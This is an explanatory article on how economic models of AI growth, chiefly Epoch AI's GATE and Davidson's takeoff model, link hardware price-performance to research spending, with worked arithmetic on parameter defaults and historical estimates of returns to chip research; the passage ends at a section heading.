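# Hardware Price-Performance as a Return to Research Spending in AI Growth Models

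## What is hardware price-performance, and why tie it to research spending?

Hardware price-performance is the amount of computation that a dollar's worth of chips can do. Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence care about it because many of their models tie an AI system's abilities to the computation used to train and run it. When price-performance improves, the same budget buys more capable AI, and machines can take over human tasks sooner. So anyone who builds such a model has to specify how fast price-performance improves.

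Modellers have mostly used one of two rules for hardware price-performance. Under a fixed trend, it improves at a set rate each year, regardless of spending. Under an R&D-driven specification, the rate depends on spending on hardware research, which covers chip design and the development of the machines and processes that chip factories use. Only the R&D-driven specification lets a modeller estimate how a jump in research spending would affect chip prices, but it needs several parameters, some of them backed by thin evidence, while a fixed trend needs little more than one.

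### One chip, worked through

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number a chip does per second.

The Nvidia H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU) from 2022. GPUs were first made for drawing images, but they also suit AI training because they do many small calculations at once. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so running continuously for a year, or roughly 31.5 million seconds, it does about 3 × 10²² FLOP. *GATE* (2025), which presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000, while the model's documentation uses $40,000. Dividing the year's computation by these prices gives about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ and 0.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar. Both round to 10¹⁸, which is GATE's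 starting value for price-performance, written H, in 2025.

Rounding this coarse is normal in the field. The quantities span such a wide range that modellers use orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and a one-third difference in the price of a chip hardly matters at that scale. Epoch AI allows about one order of magnitude of uncertainty in the starting value of H.

The figure measures computation per year for each dollar of purchase price, but a chip lasts several years. In GATE, the stock of chips wears out at 30% a year, so a dollar buys roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP over a chip's life. The figure also assumes the chip runs at its peak speed and omits the cost of the cooling, networking and electricity that a large installation needs.

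How much a FLOP achieves depends on the algorithm, so the models track effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by a factor for software efficiency. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) gives the example that one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. In GATE, a dollar buys H × S units of effective compute per year, where H is hardware price-performance and S is the software factor, set to 1 at the start of 2025. If H doubles while S grows fivefold, effective compute becomes ten times cheaper. Better algorithms speed up every chip already in a data centre, while a better chip helps only those who buy it.

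### How fast chips have become cheaper

The usual historical estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu. They fitted an exponential trend to 470 GPUs that AMD, Intel and Nvidia released between 2006 and 2021, and found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72 years. The 26 chips that machine-learning researchers commonly used improved somewhat faster. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu suspected that this partly reflected laboratories shifting to better chips over time, so they settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years and called anything under two years or over three implausible given their data.

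The newest figure falls outside that range. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 AI chips and weights each by quarterly spending on it from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. By that measure, price-performance grew 49% a year after inflation, doubling every 1.7 years.

| What the estimate covers | Doubling time | Growth per year | Years to improve tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu) | 2.46 years | 33% | 8.2 |
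| The 26 GPUs common in machine learning (same source) | 2.07 years | 40% | 6.9 |
| The best-value GPUs of each month (same source) | 2.95 years | 26% | 9.8 |
| AI chips sold 2023–2025, weighted by spending (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 49% | 5.8 |

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, still lists the 49% figure. But Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated two weeks later, reports a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, with Nvidia's latest generation, Blackwell, continuing the pattern.

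The two figures conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods and average the chips differently. The faster one is based on twelve quarters and largely reflects a single change of chip generation. Price-performance grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell chips came to dominate the market. The first and last quarters alone imply growth of about 40% a year, and the confidence interval runs from 36% to 66%. Twelve quarters are too few to attribute the recent speed-up to the money now going into AI hardware, and a doubling time of about 2.5 years seems the safer guide to the long run.

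Measurement is also a problem because chips have gained speed partly by using shorter, less precise numbers. An estimate that counts a 4-bit operation as equal to a 16-bit one overstates progress. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, popularised the claim that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, known as "Huang's law". *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this claim mixes precisions in the same way, and so gives nearly double the progress the paper measures. The 49% figure avoids the problem by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits it handles.

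Measured price-performance also depends on chip sellers' profit margins. Google pays its manufacturing partners for its own chips, so Epoch AI prices those chips close to what they cost to make. The best of them delivers about two and a half times the computation per dollar of the average chip sold. Most buyers pay Nvidia's price, which includes a large profit margin. If Nvidia cut that margin, measured price-performance would rise without any new research.

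### The price of a given ability falls much faster

Readers who follow AI news will have seen much larger numbers than 49%. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark falls 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% in January 2025 at about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model scored as well at $0.0004 a question.

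Chips explain only a small part of this. If hardware gets 1.49 times cheaper in a year and the ability gets 13 times cheaper, something else must account for the remaining factor of nearly nine. Better algorithms are the obvious candidate. The studies that *GATE* cites find that the computation needed to reach the same benchmark accuracy halves every 9 to 16 months, a gain of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year. That still leaves much of the price drop unexplained. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium when they first reach a new level of performance, and that competition then erodes it. This would fit their finding that the price of a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

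The 13-fold figure is also one estimate among many. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of annual declines from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of AI services for quality and found a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly a halving. Zhu also found that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling, because models that reason at length increased the use of tokens (the units of text in which companies bill) faster than token prices fell. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data shifted Zhu's index by 0.49 log points a year, a large change given that the ranking of the models barely moved.

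None of these figures should be used for H. Putting 13-fold growth into the hardware equation would count algorithmic progress twice, once there and again in S.

### From a set price path to a research budget

The models discussed here descend from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, usually called the biological anchors report. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, using the human brain and evolution as reference points, and then asked when someone could afford that much. She set the path of chip prices in advance, with FLOP/s per dollar doubling about every 2.5 years around 2025. She chose a rate slower than Moore's law (the old rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years or so) but faster than the doubling every three to four years that she saw between 2008 and 2018. Her report does not model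 spending on hardware research separately, so any effect of that spending is already included in the assumed doubling time.

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023) extends Cotra's framework and replaces its price path. The model calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, FLOP per dollar, and dollars spent, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of their growth rates. FLOP per dollar now depends on hardware research spending through a semi-endogenous growth model. In this kind of model, research produces progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find, so steady progress needs ever more research. As AI automates some of the research, hardware improves faster.

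Davidson's median date for AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks is 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's 2053, although both use the same estimates of the computation required. Davidson attributes the difference to a larger maximum training budget, the extra speed from automation in general, and the possibility of using enormous amounts of computation to run the AI after training, so the hardware assumption explains at most part of it.

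GATE, which Epoch AI published in March 2025, keeps the link between research and chip prices but calculates the research budget within the model. In Davidson's model, the user chooses how fast research spending grows. In GATE, a social planner, an imagined decision-maker, divides the whole economy's output between consumption, ordinary investment and AI to maximise long-run welfare. The planner can spend on hardware research, software research and more chips. The rate at which chips improve in 2025 is still an input. Epoch AI sets it at 27.5% a year, which, compounded continuously, doubles price-performance every 2.5 years.

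### Why the choice matters

Hardware is currently a minor contributor to AI progress. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the computation used to train the largest language models grows about fivefold a year, while the cost of training them grows 3.5-fold. Cheaper chips add a factor of 1.49, for a combined 5.2, so most of the growth comes from spending. GATE's default assumption is that AI able to do every economic task needs about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP of training, nearly 11 orders of magnitude more than the 5 × 10²⁵ used in the largest run at the start of 2025. Cheaper chips alone, on the trend of 2006 to 2021, would take almost 90 years to close that gap. Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for long before the size of the economy limits it, and from then on the pace of hardware and software progress matters much more.

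A fixed trend and an R&D-driven specification can give nearly the same forecast as long as research spending grows at its usual pace, but they diverge when that pace changes. If the industry halved its research budget, chips would keep improving at the same rate under a fixed trend, which is hard to believe. If AI made the economy richer and some of the gain went into chip research, a fixed trend would also miss the effect of that extra research, and with it the feedback loop in which cheaper chips lead to more automation, more output and more research.

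Suppose, purely for illustration, that the world has spent $1 trillion on hardware research to date and someone now adds another trillion. Epoch AI puts current world spending at very roughly $100 billion a year. If price-performance follows a fixed trend, the extra money doesn't change it. In the simplest R&D-driven model, with no wasted effort and no upper limit, the effect depends on the return to hardware research, which is the number of times price-performance doubles when research input doubles. A return of 1 gives one doubling, which would take 2.5 years on the fixed trend. GATE's default return, which Epoch AI took from Davidson, is 5.2. That gives 5.2 doublings, a 37-fold improvement that would take 13 years on the fixed trend.

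GATE would show a far smaller jump from a sudden trillion dollars of research spending. Its default settings assume that rushed research teams duplicate much of one another's work, and that gains shrink as chips approach a physical limit. Price-performance can therefore respond slowly over the first few years, which determine most forecasts, even if the return to research is high on paper.

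## How does GATE turn research dollars into cheaper computation?

GATE handles hardware progress with a single equation. At any moment, the growth rate of price-performance depends on how good chips already are and on how much money goes into improving them:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ

R is world spending on hardware research, in dollars a year. The duplication exponent λ controls how strongly that spending speeds up progress. The fishing-out exponent φ controls how much progress slows as chips get better, on the theory that engineers make the easy improvements first. θ is a scaling constant that modellers choose so that the equation matches the growth they see today.

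GATE also multiplies the growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 in 2025 and falls towards 0 as chips approach the ceiling, H max. Holding that factor at 1 makes the effect of research spending easier to see.

### Where the equation comes from

The economist Charles Jones proposed this form in 1995 in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models, such as Paul Romer's of 1990, implied that an economy with more researchers would grow faster for ever. Jones explains on his web page, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, that the history of the industrialised economies contradicts this. He therefore changed Romer's model so that long-run growth depends on the growth rate of research effort rather than its size.

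Jones modelled the productivity of whole economies, and others have since applied his equation to single technologies, including computer hardware, crops and medicines. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion and point out that older theories are special cases of it. If φ and λ are both zero, H and R drop out of the equation and price-performance grows at the constant rate θ. If φ is zero and λ is 1, the equation becomes Romer's, and doubling research doubles the growth rate permanently.

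Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that the number of transistors on a chip kept growing about 35% a year from the early 1970s while research effort rose 18-fold. Under Romer's assumptions, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold too. Jones concludes that each further improvement became harder to find, which corresponds to a positive φ. The same history would also fit a fixed trend that research doesn't affect, and Erdil and colleagues admit that in many fields no measure of research input fits the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0.

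The symbol φ is defined differently in GATE and in some of the growth literature. GATE's equation is for the growth rate of productivity, and its φ corresponds to the exponent that Jones calls β in his 2021 paper. In some papers, Jones instead writes the equation for the absolute gain in productivity, so his φ equals 1 minus GATE's. A GATE value of 0.08 becomes 0.92 in that notation, and a positive φ no longer means that proportional gains get harder.

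### How Epoch AI set the defaults

| Quantity | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting price-performance (H) | 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ | Speed and price of an Nvidia H100 |
| Starting research spending (R) | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion | Accounts of five firms, extrapolated to 100 |
| Starting growth of H | 27.5% a year | Doubling every 2 to 3 years | Trend in GPU price-performance |
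| Duplication exponent (λ) | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | A chess program, adjusted for the price of research |
| Fishing-out exponent (φ) | 0.0769 in the paper | 0.01 to 1 | Davidson's estimate of the return to research |
| Scaling constant (θ) | 0.192 in the paper | 0.001 to 1,000 | Solved from the other values |

The growth rates in this discussion are compounded continuously, so growth of 27.5% means that a dollar buys about 32% more computation after a year.

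Epoch AI extrapolated most of the spending figure from the 2022 research budgets of five firms: the chip designers Nvidia ($5.3 billion) and AMD ($5 billion), the manufacturer TSMC ($5.5 billion), Intel ($17.5 billion), which both designs and makes chips, and ASML ($3.4 billion), which builds machines for chip factories. It assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third-largest is a third of it, and so on down to a hundredth. The 100 budgets add up to just over five times Intel's, or about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up to $100 billion.

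The five known budgets come to $37 billion, so more than half of the total is estimated using Zipf's law. The list leaves out Samsung, which Jones names among the companies that drove Moore's law. The budgets come from 2022 accounts, although the simulation starts in 2025, and they include all of each firm's research spending, not just spending on AI chips. Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of ten in either direction.

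An error in the figure for today's spending would have a limited effect. The modellers choose θ to match today's growth, so the starting growth rate would still be 27.5%. The error would only change the size of future budgets relative to today's. If the industry really spends $200 billion, a given future budget is half as large a multiple of today's, and produces about 9% less growth than GATE would calculate.

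Epoch AI set λ to 0.14 by multiplying two exponents. The first, about 0.4, relates progress to human labour. Erdil and colleagues estimated it for Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because it had by far the best data of the software they studied. But GATE's research input is money, and when a lot of money arrives at once, part of it goes into higher prices for the same research. Epoch AI therefore multiplied 0.4 by a second exponent, 0.35. With these values, doubling the budget buys 1.27 times as much research, which raises the growth rate by a factor of 1.10.

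The exponent that governs chip research in GATE comes from a chess program, a source that *GATE* says anchors it only weakly. The exponent's range is wide enough to change the model's basic behavior. A tenfold increase in spending would raise the rate at which chips improve by 15% at the bottom of the range and by a factor of ten at the top.

Solving the equation for θ with the other values gives 0.275 × (10¹⁸)^0.0769 × (10¹¹)^(−0.14) = 0.275 × 24.2 × 0.0288 = 0.192. Epoch AI gives θ a range of three orders of magnitude because small changes in the exponents have a large effect on its value, so it makes sense to vary θ only together with the exponents. With the default exponents, a θ of 1,000 would make chips improve by more than 100,000% a year.

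### What more money buys

Dividing the equation by its own value at the start of 2025 removes θ and makes the arithmetic much easier:

growth rate of H = 27.5% × (H ÷ 10¹⁸)^(−φ) × (R ÷ $100 billion)^λ

Suppose research spending rises tenfold overnight, from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. Chips are no better yet, so the H term is still 1. The spending term is 10^0.14, or 1.38, so the growth rate rises from 27.5% to 38%. The doubling time of price-performance falls by about eight months, from 2.5 years to 1.8.

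Smaller changes in spending have little effect. Doubling the budget raises growth to 30%, and halving it lowers growth to 25%. GATE's default is therefore only a little better than a fixed trend, under which halving the budget would change nothing. Even if the industry cut its research by nine-tenths, chips in GATE would still improve by 20% a year, which seems too high for an industry that had laid off most of its engineers. Doubling the growth rate to 55% would take 141 times the spending, or $14 trillion a year, about an eighth of the $110 trillion that GATE uses for world output.

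These results depend only on λ, because chips have no time to improve in any of the examples. The effect of φ appears only as H rises.

### What a hundredfold gain costs

Suppose that H has risen a hundredfold, to 10²⁰, and that the industry still spends $100 billion a year. The spending term is back at 1. With *GATE*'s φ of 0.0769, the H term is 100^(−0.0769), or 0.70, so growth falls to 19% and price-performance doubles every 3.6 years. To get back to 27.5%, the industry would have to spend 12.5 times as much, about $1.25 trillion a year.

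The growth rate slides down gradually on the way there. Erdil and colleagues give an exact solution of the equation, and when spending stays constant it reduces to a simple rule:

(H ÷ 10¹⁸)^φ = 1 + φ × 27.5% × years

Under this rule, a hundredfold gain takes 20 years on a flat budget, compared with just under 17 on a fixed trend of 27.5%. Fishing-out at this strength is mild, but offsetting it is expensive because λ is so small that extra spending has little effect.

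### Steady growth in the long run

The ratio λ/φ, the return to hardware research, determines how fast H eventually grows when research spending grows by the same percentage every year.

Each 1% rise in spending raises the growth rate of H by λ percent, as a proportion of itself. Each 1% rise in H lowers it by φ percent. The growth rate holds still only when the two effects cancel, which happens when

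λ × (growth of R) = φ × (growth of H)

or, rearranged,

growth of H = (λ/φ) × (growth of R)

With λ at 0.14 and φ at 0.0769, the return is 1.8. To keep chips improving at 27.5% a year, research spending must grow by 27.5 ÷ 1.8, or about 15% a year. At that pace, the spending term raises the growth rate by 2.1% a year in relative terms, and the H term lowers it by the same amount. If chips were improving faster or slower than 27.5% while spending grew at 15%, their growth rate would move back toward 27.5%.

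If the world economy grows at 3% a year and research spending at 15%, research spending rises from about 0.09% of output to 1% in 20 years. If it instead kept a constant share of output, it would grow at only 3% a year, and the growth of price-performance would eventually fall to about 5.5%. So under GATE's equation, today's trend continues only if research takes a rising share of output for a long time or the economy grows much faster than ours. GATE can produce that faster growth because AI raises output.

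Reaching the steady rate takes a very long time, though. Near that rate, the remaining gap closes at λ times the growth rate of spending. If spending grows 15% a year, about 2% of the gap closes each year, and closing half of it takes 33 years. A low λ slows hardware's response in the short run and also delays the long run, in which the return to research determines the outcome.

A permanent rise in the level of spending shows the same thing. Suppose research spending is growing at 15% a year and a government programme doubles it without changing that growth rate. Chip progress speeds up from 27.5% to 30% a year, then gradually returns to 27.5%. The lasting effect is on the level of H, which eventually reaches 2^1.8, or about 3.5, times what it would have been, though after ten years it is only 28% higher.

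### Two documents, two returns

Epoch AI describes GATE in a technical paper and in online documentation. Both start from Davidson's return of 5.2, but they imply different values of φ.

In the paper, Epoch AI treats 5.2 as the return to research before adjusting for the price of research, and divides the unadjusted exponent of 0.4 by 5.2 to get a φ of 0.0769. But dollars enter the equation with an exponent of 0.14, so the return to research spending is 0.14 ÷ 0.0769, or 1.8. The documentation defines the return as λ/φ and lists it as 5.2, with a λ of 0.14, which would require a φ of 0.14 ÷ 5.2, or about 0.027.

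| | Defaults in the paper | Defaults in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research spending (λ/φ) | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| Fishing-out exponent (φ) | 0.0769 | 0.027 |
| θ needed for 27.5% starting growth | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Growth of H after a hundredfold gain, with spending still $100 billion | 19% | 24% |
| Spending that would restore 27.5% at that point | $1.25 trillion a year | $240 billion a year |
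| Growth in spending that sustains 27.5% indefinitely | 15% a year | 5% a year |
| Eventual gain in H from permanently doubling spending | 3.5-fold | 37-fold |

These figures are calculated from the published defaults, and the code behind GATE's interactive simulator might use either φ. Which one makes more sense depends on whether Davidson's research input measures dollars or the amount of research they bought. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by another to estimate a return, as Davidson did, can mislead when λ is small, and GATE's λ is very small.

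The gap between the two returns matters a lot in the long run. If sustaining today's progress takes 5% more research money each year, the world can keep that up for generations. If it takes 15%, research spending has to take up a noticeably larger share of output within a couple of decades. Epoch AI lists the returns to hardware and software research among the parameters that matter most in GATE, along with the training requirement and the range of computation over which automation spreads.

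Over ten years, however, the choice matters much less. The next table compares four budgets using the equation's exact solution, again without a ceiling. On a fixed trend of 27.5%, H would rise 15.6-fold over the decade regardless of what the industry spent.

| Research spending | Spending in year ten | Gain in H, return of 1.8 | Gain in H, return of 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | $100 billion | 12-fold | 14-fold |
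| Grows 5.3% a year | $170 billion | 13-fold | 15.6-fold |
| Grows 15.1% a year | $450 billion | 15.6-fold | 19-fold |
| Grows 30% a year | $2 trillion | 21-fold | 26-fold |

The most and least favourable cells differ by a factor of just over two, although spending in the last row ends up 20 times higher than in the first. Within a row, the results for the two returns differ by a quarter at most. The discrepancy between the documents matters little for chip prices in 2035, but it could be decisive for prices in 2060 unless the ceiling determines them by then.

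If spending grows at a steady rate, the hardware equation by itself has H settling into steady growth whatever the return. Epoch AI's documentation nonetheless says that returns above 1 produce hyperbolic growth, which keeps accelerating and would reach infinity at a finite date, and that returns below 1 produce slowing progress even as investment rises.

The threshold applies when better chips lead to a larger research budget. If research input R rose in proportion to price-performance H, the growth rate would vary with H^(λ−φ). It would then rise over time whenever λ is larger than φ, which is the same as a return above 1. Both versions of the defaults meet this condition, but the acceleration would be slow. Without a ceiling, H would reach infinity after about 58 years with the paper's φ and 32 years with the documentation's. In GATE the link from chips to research money is looser, because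 it runs through automation, output and the planner's decision about how to divide that output.

### Research measured in dollars

GATE's equation measures research effort in dollars, while Jones's uses the number of researchers. *GATE* defends this choice on practical grounds. Modellers don't have to track how much research people do and how much AI does, and users who think human researchers are the bottleneck can lower λ. *GATE* also argues that as AI takes over parts of research, total spending becomes a more natural measure of effort than headcount.

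Measuring research input in dollars instead of people removes a limit that is central to Jones's theory. If ideas come from people, the research workforce can't grow faster than the population forever, and in Jones's simple model, long-run growth is proportional to population growth. In GATE, automation can raise output far faster than population, and the planner can put some of that output into chip research, so population growth doesn't limit research spending in the same way.

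GATE also keeps λ at 0.14 throughout a simulation, both before and after AI can do research. Epoch AI got this value by multiplying 0.4 by 0.35, because extra money partly bids up the price of research. That adjustment makes sense while research depends on scarce specialists who take years to train. If AI systems could do the work, the industry could add researchers by running more copies, and extra money would bid up their price much less. With no adjustment, λ would be 0.4, and a tenfold increase in spending would raise the growth of price-performance to 69% a year instead of 38%. If the 0.4 is right, GATE's default therefore probably understates the effect of extra spending late in a simulation.

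Spending is an awkward measure even for the present. Erdil and colleagues note that economists often correct for price effects by dividing research spending by researchers' wages, but that this can also fail because the next researcher a firm hires may be less productive than its average one.

The equation also has no delay, so money spent on research this year raises growth this year. In practice, a new manufacturing process or chip design takes time to reach customers. Omitting the delay matters little when budgets are steady, but it overstates progress in the first years of a sudden surge in spending.

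### New chips and old chips

Hardware and software progress raise the stock of effective compute at different speeds because better hardware improves only new chips, while better software improves existing ones too. In *GATE*, software progress raises the whole stock in proportion, wear and failure remove 30% of it a year, and new purchases add to it according to the current values of H and S.

Suppose a data centre has 100 units of effective compute and buys 30 units a year, just enough to replace what wears out. If software efficiency doubles, it has 200 units immediately. If hardware price-performance doubles instead, it still has 100 units at first, but its budget now buys 60 units a year. Its stock climbs to 126 units after one year, 150 after about two and a third, and 178 after five, approaching but never reaching 200.

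The lag shrinks when the industry expands quickly, because most chips are then recent. GATE starts with $200 billion a year of spending on chips. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per year per dollar, that buys 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year of new capacity before adjustment costs. Epoch AI cites estimates of between 10²⁹ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year for the world's stock of AI computation. With purchases on that scale, a better chip could make up a large part of the stock within a year or two. If chip buying levelled off, hardware gains would take several years to spread, while software gains would still arrive at once.

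## Where do estimates of the return to hardware research come from?

GATE's hardware equation uses an estimate that Epoch AI took from Tom Davidson: each doubling of research input produces 5.2 doublings of price-performance. Davidson derived it in the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind the 2023 summary, and described the estimates in that part of the work as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". The return to hardware research has better data behind it than most of the others. But it is the growth rate of price-performance divided by the growth rate of research input, and the second rate changes a lot depending on whose research spending counts.

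### The calculation behind 5.2

Davidson assumed that price-performance, measured in FLOP per dollar, depends on cumulative research input, which is all the money the industry has ever spent on chip research, adjusted for inflation. If each doubling of cumulative input doubles price-performance r times, then r is the growth rate of price-performance divided by the growth rate of cumulative input.

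The spending data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (working paper, 2017; *American Economic Review*, 2020). Davidson extended their series beyond 2015 using recent growth rates. Davidson took price-performance values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from the appendix to Cotra's biological anchors report, and a separate GPU trend from Epoch AI.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar, per year | Growth of cumulative research input, per year | Return |
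|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |

The rates are continuously compounded, and rounding explains the small mismatch in the 1970–2008 row. Davidson chose the GPU row as the best guide to the present. Epoch AI's range of 4.3 to 7.1 matches the lowest and highest rows.

The input column also gives a rough estimate of total spending on chip research so far. Davidson puts the semiconductor industry's research spending in 2022 at about $80 billion. If that added about 5.4% to the running total, the total was around $1.5 trillion.

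The rows give different returns, so the return is not a fixed property of chip research. With the return of 7.1 from the years before 2008, the 5.4% growth in research input after 2008 should have made FLOP per dollar grow 38% a year, but it grew only 23%. Davidson acknowledges that the model explains only part of the slowdown, because growth in research input also slowed, but by less.

Davidson also expected chip progress to keep slowing through the 2020s, because real spending on semiconductor research had grown only about 4% a year between 2000 and 2020. In the model, a return of 5.2 on input growth of 4% gives continuous growth of 21% a year, or a doubling every 3.3 years. Epoch AI has since measured growth of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025, or 40% compounded continuously. Three years dominated by one change of chip generation can't refute the model, but they don't support the forecast.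 Davidson had noted that the forecast could be wrong because research on AI chips was probably growing faster than semiconductor research as a whole.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

Bloom and colleagues used Moore's law as one test of whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant rate, as many growth models assume. They weren't trying to forecast chip prices.

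Bloom and colleagues based their measure of research effort on the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip-factory equipment from around the world. Many of these firms also do unrelated research, so they used patent records to estimate how much of each budget went into semiconductors. They then divided this spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree to get the number of skilled people it could hire. Without this step, research effort would appear to rise with wages even if the same number of people were doing the work.

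They measured output by the number of transistors on a chip. They treated its growth as a constant 35% a year since 1971 and pointed out that any recent slowdown would strengthen their result.

By this count, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. The technology's growth rate stayed at 35% a year, so research productivity, defined as that growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. Dividing 35% by 6.8% gives a return of 5.1.

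That is very close to Davidson's 5.2, but Davidson used the same spending data, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The remaining differences partly offset each other, because transistor counts grew faster than GPU FLOP per dollar, and the research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured over four decades also grew faster than Davidson's input did after 2006.

### How ideas can get harder to find while the return stays high

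A return above 5 is consistent with the title of the paper that supplied the data. Ideas get harder to find whenever the fishing-out exponent φ is positive, and the return exceeds 1 whenever φ is smaller than the duplication exponent λ. Both conditions hold for any φ between zero and λ.

In Davidson's formula, if the return is r, each doubling of price-performance takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. For a return of 5.2, this factor is 1.14, so each doubling takes 14% more research than the last. The tenth doubling takes 3.3 times as much as the first, and all ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, require cumulative research to grow only 3.8-fold.

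Returns in other fields look very different. Bloom and colleagues estimated how strongly returns diminish in each field, assuming λ is 1. The inverse of their estimate is the return, and the same formula gives the rising cost of each doubling.

| What improves | Diminishing returns (φ if λ = 1) | Return | Research per doubling, relative to the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 times |
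| Sales of listed US firms, over three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 times |
| Productivity of the US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 10.6 times |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 (two measures) | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 23 to 147 times |

Semiconductors have the mildest diminishing returns of any field Bloom and colleagues study, yet research productivity fell faster in chips (6.8% a year) than in the economy as a whole (5.3%). They attribute this to how quickly chip research grew. Research productivity falls as a technology advances, and chips advanced by 35% a year while the economy's productivity rose by about 1.5%. Firms kept adding researchers because demand for better chips was growing fast enough to make the extra research worthwhile.

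The comparison supports treating hardware differently from the rest of the economy, as GATE does. But the high return comes from one unusual industry during one period, and other technologies give little reason to expect it to last.

### What steady growth leaves undetermined

GATE needs separate values for λ and φ, but data from steady growth can't provide them. When H grows at a steady rate, the effects of rising budgets and fishing-out cancel, so the growth rates of H and of research spending determine only the ratio λ/φ.

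A model with λ = 1 and φ = 0.19 has a return of 5.2, as does one with λ = 0.14 and φ = 0.027. If research spending grows 5.3% a year, price-performance grows 27.5% a year indefinitely in both models. Their predictions differ only when spending leaves its trend. If the industry doubled its research budget overnight, price-performance would grow 55% a year with λ = 1 and 30% with λ = 0.14. A modeller can't use decades of smooth exponential growth to determine which of these to expect.

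A robustness check by Bloom and colleagues illustrates the problem. Their main results assume that λ is 1, partly because they found no consensus on its value. When they set it to 0.75, research productivity for Moore's law falls by 5.1% a year rather than 6.8%. The implied φ drops from 0.19 to 0.15, but the return stays at 5.1.

The ratio itself is safe only if growth really was steady, and this condition matters more when λ is small. When the two effects don't cancel, the growth rate of H changes each year by a proportion equal to

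λ × (growth of research spending) − φ × (growth of H)

Suppose that spending grows 5.3% a year and price-performance currently grows 27.5%, but that the 27.5% is slipping by 1% of itself each year. After a decade, the doubling time would have gone from 2.5 years to 2.8. Epoch AI's confidence interval for the GPU doubling time is about half a year wide, so a drift this slow would be hard to detect. It would still change the answer:

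| Duplication exponent (λ) | Return if growth is steady | Return if growth slips by 1% of itself a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 5.2 | 3.5 |
| 0.14 | 5.2 | 2.2 |

When λ is low, growing budgets do little to speed up progress, so even a slight slowdown implies that fishing-out is much stronger than the ratio of growth rates suggests. Erdil and colleagues therefore warn against taking the ratio at face value in this case.

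The actual slowdown was much larger than 1% a year. In Davidson's data, the growth of FLOP per dollar fell from 61% a year in 1970–2008 to 23% in 2008–2018. The midpoints of those periods are 24 years apart, so the growth rate fell by about 4% of its value each year. If fishing-out caused all of that decline, a λ of 1 gives a return of about 4.4 over the whole period, and a λ of 0.14 gives roughly 1.5. These figures are crude because they rely on three readings of chip prices and ignore every other cause of the slowdown, but the gap between them is large.

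The same calculation is relevant to choosing between the two returns to research spending, 1.8 in *GATE* and 5.2 in Epoch AI's documentation. Davidson measured input in inflation-adjusted dollars, so the interpretation of the estimate in the documentation is correct. But 5.2 is a sound estimate only if λ is fairly close to 1 or growth has been steady, and Epoch AI assumes a λ of 0.14. With that λ, 1.8 is probably closer to what the historical data imply, even though the reasoning behind it doesn't match Davidson's method.

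### Whose research, in which dollars, and when

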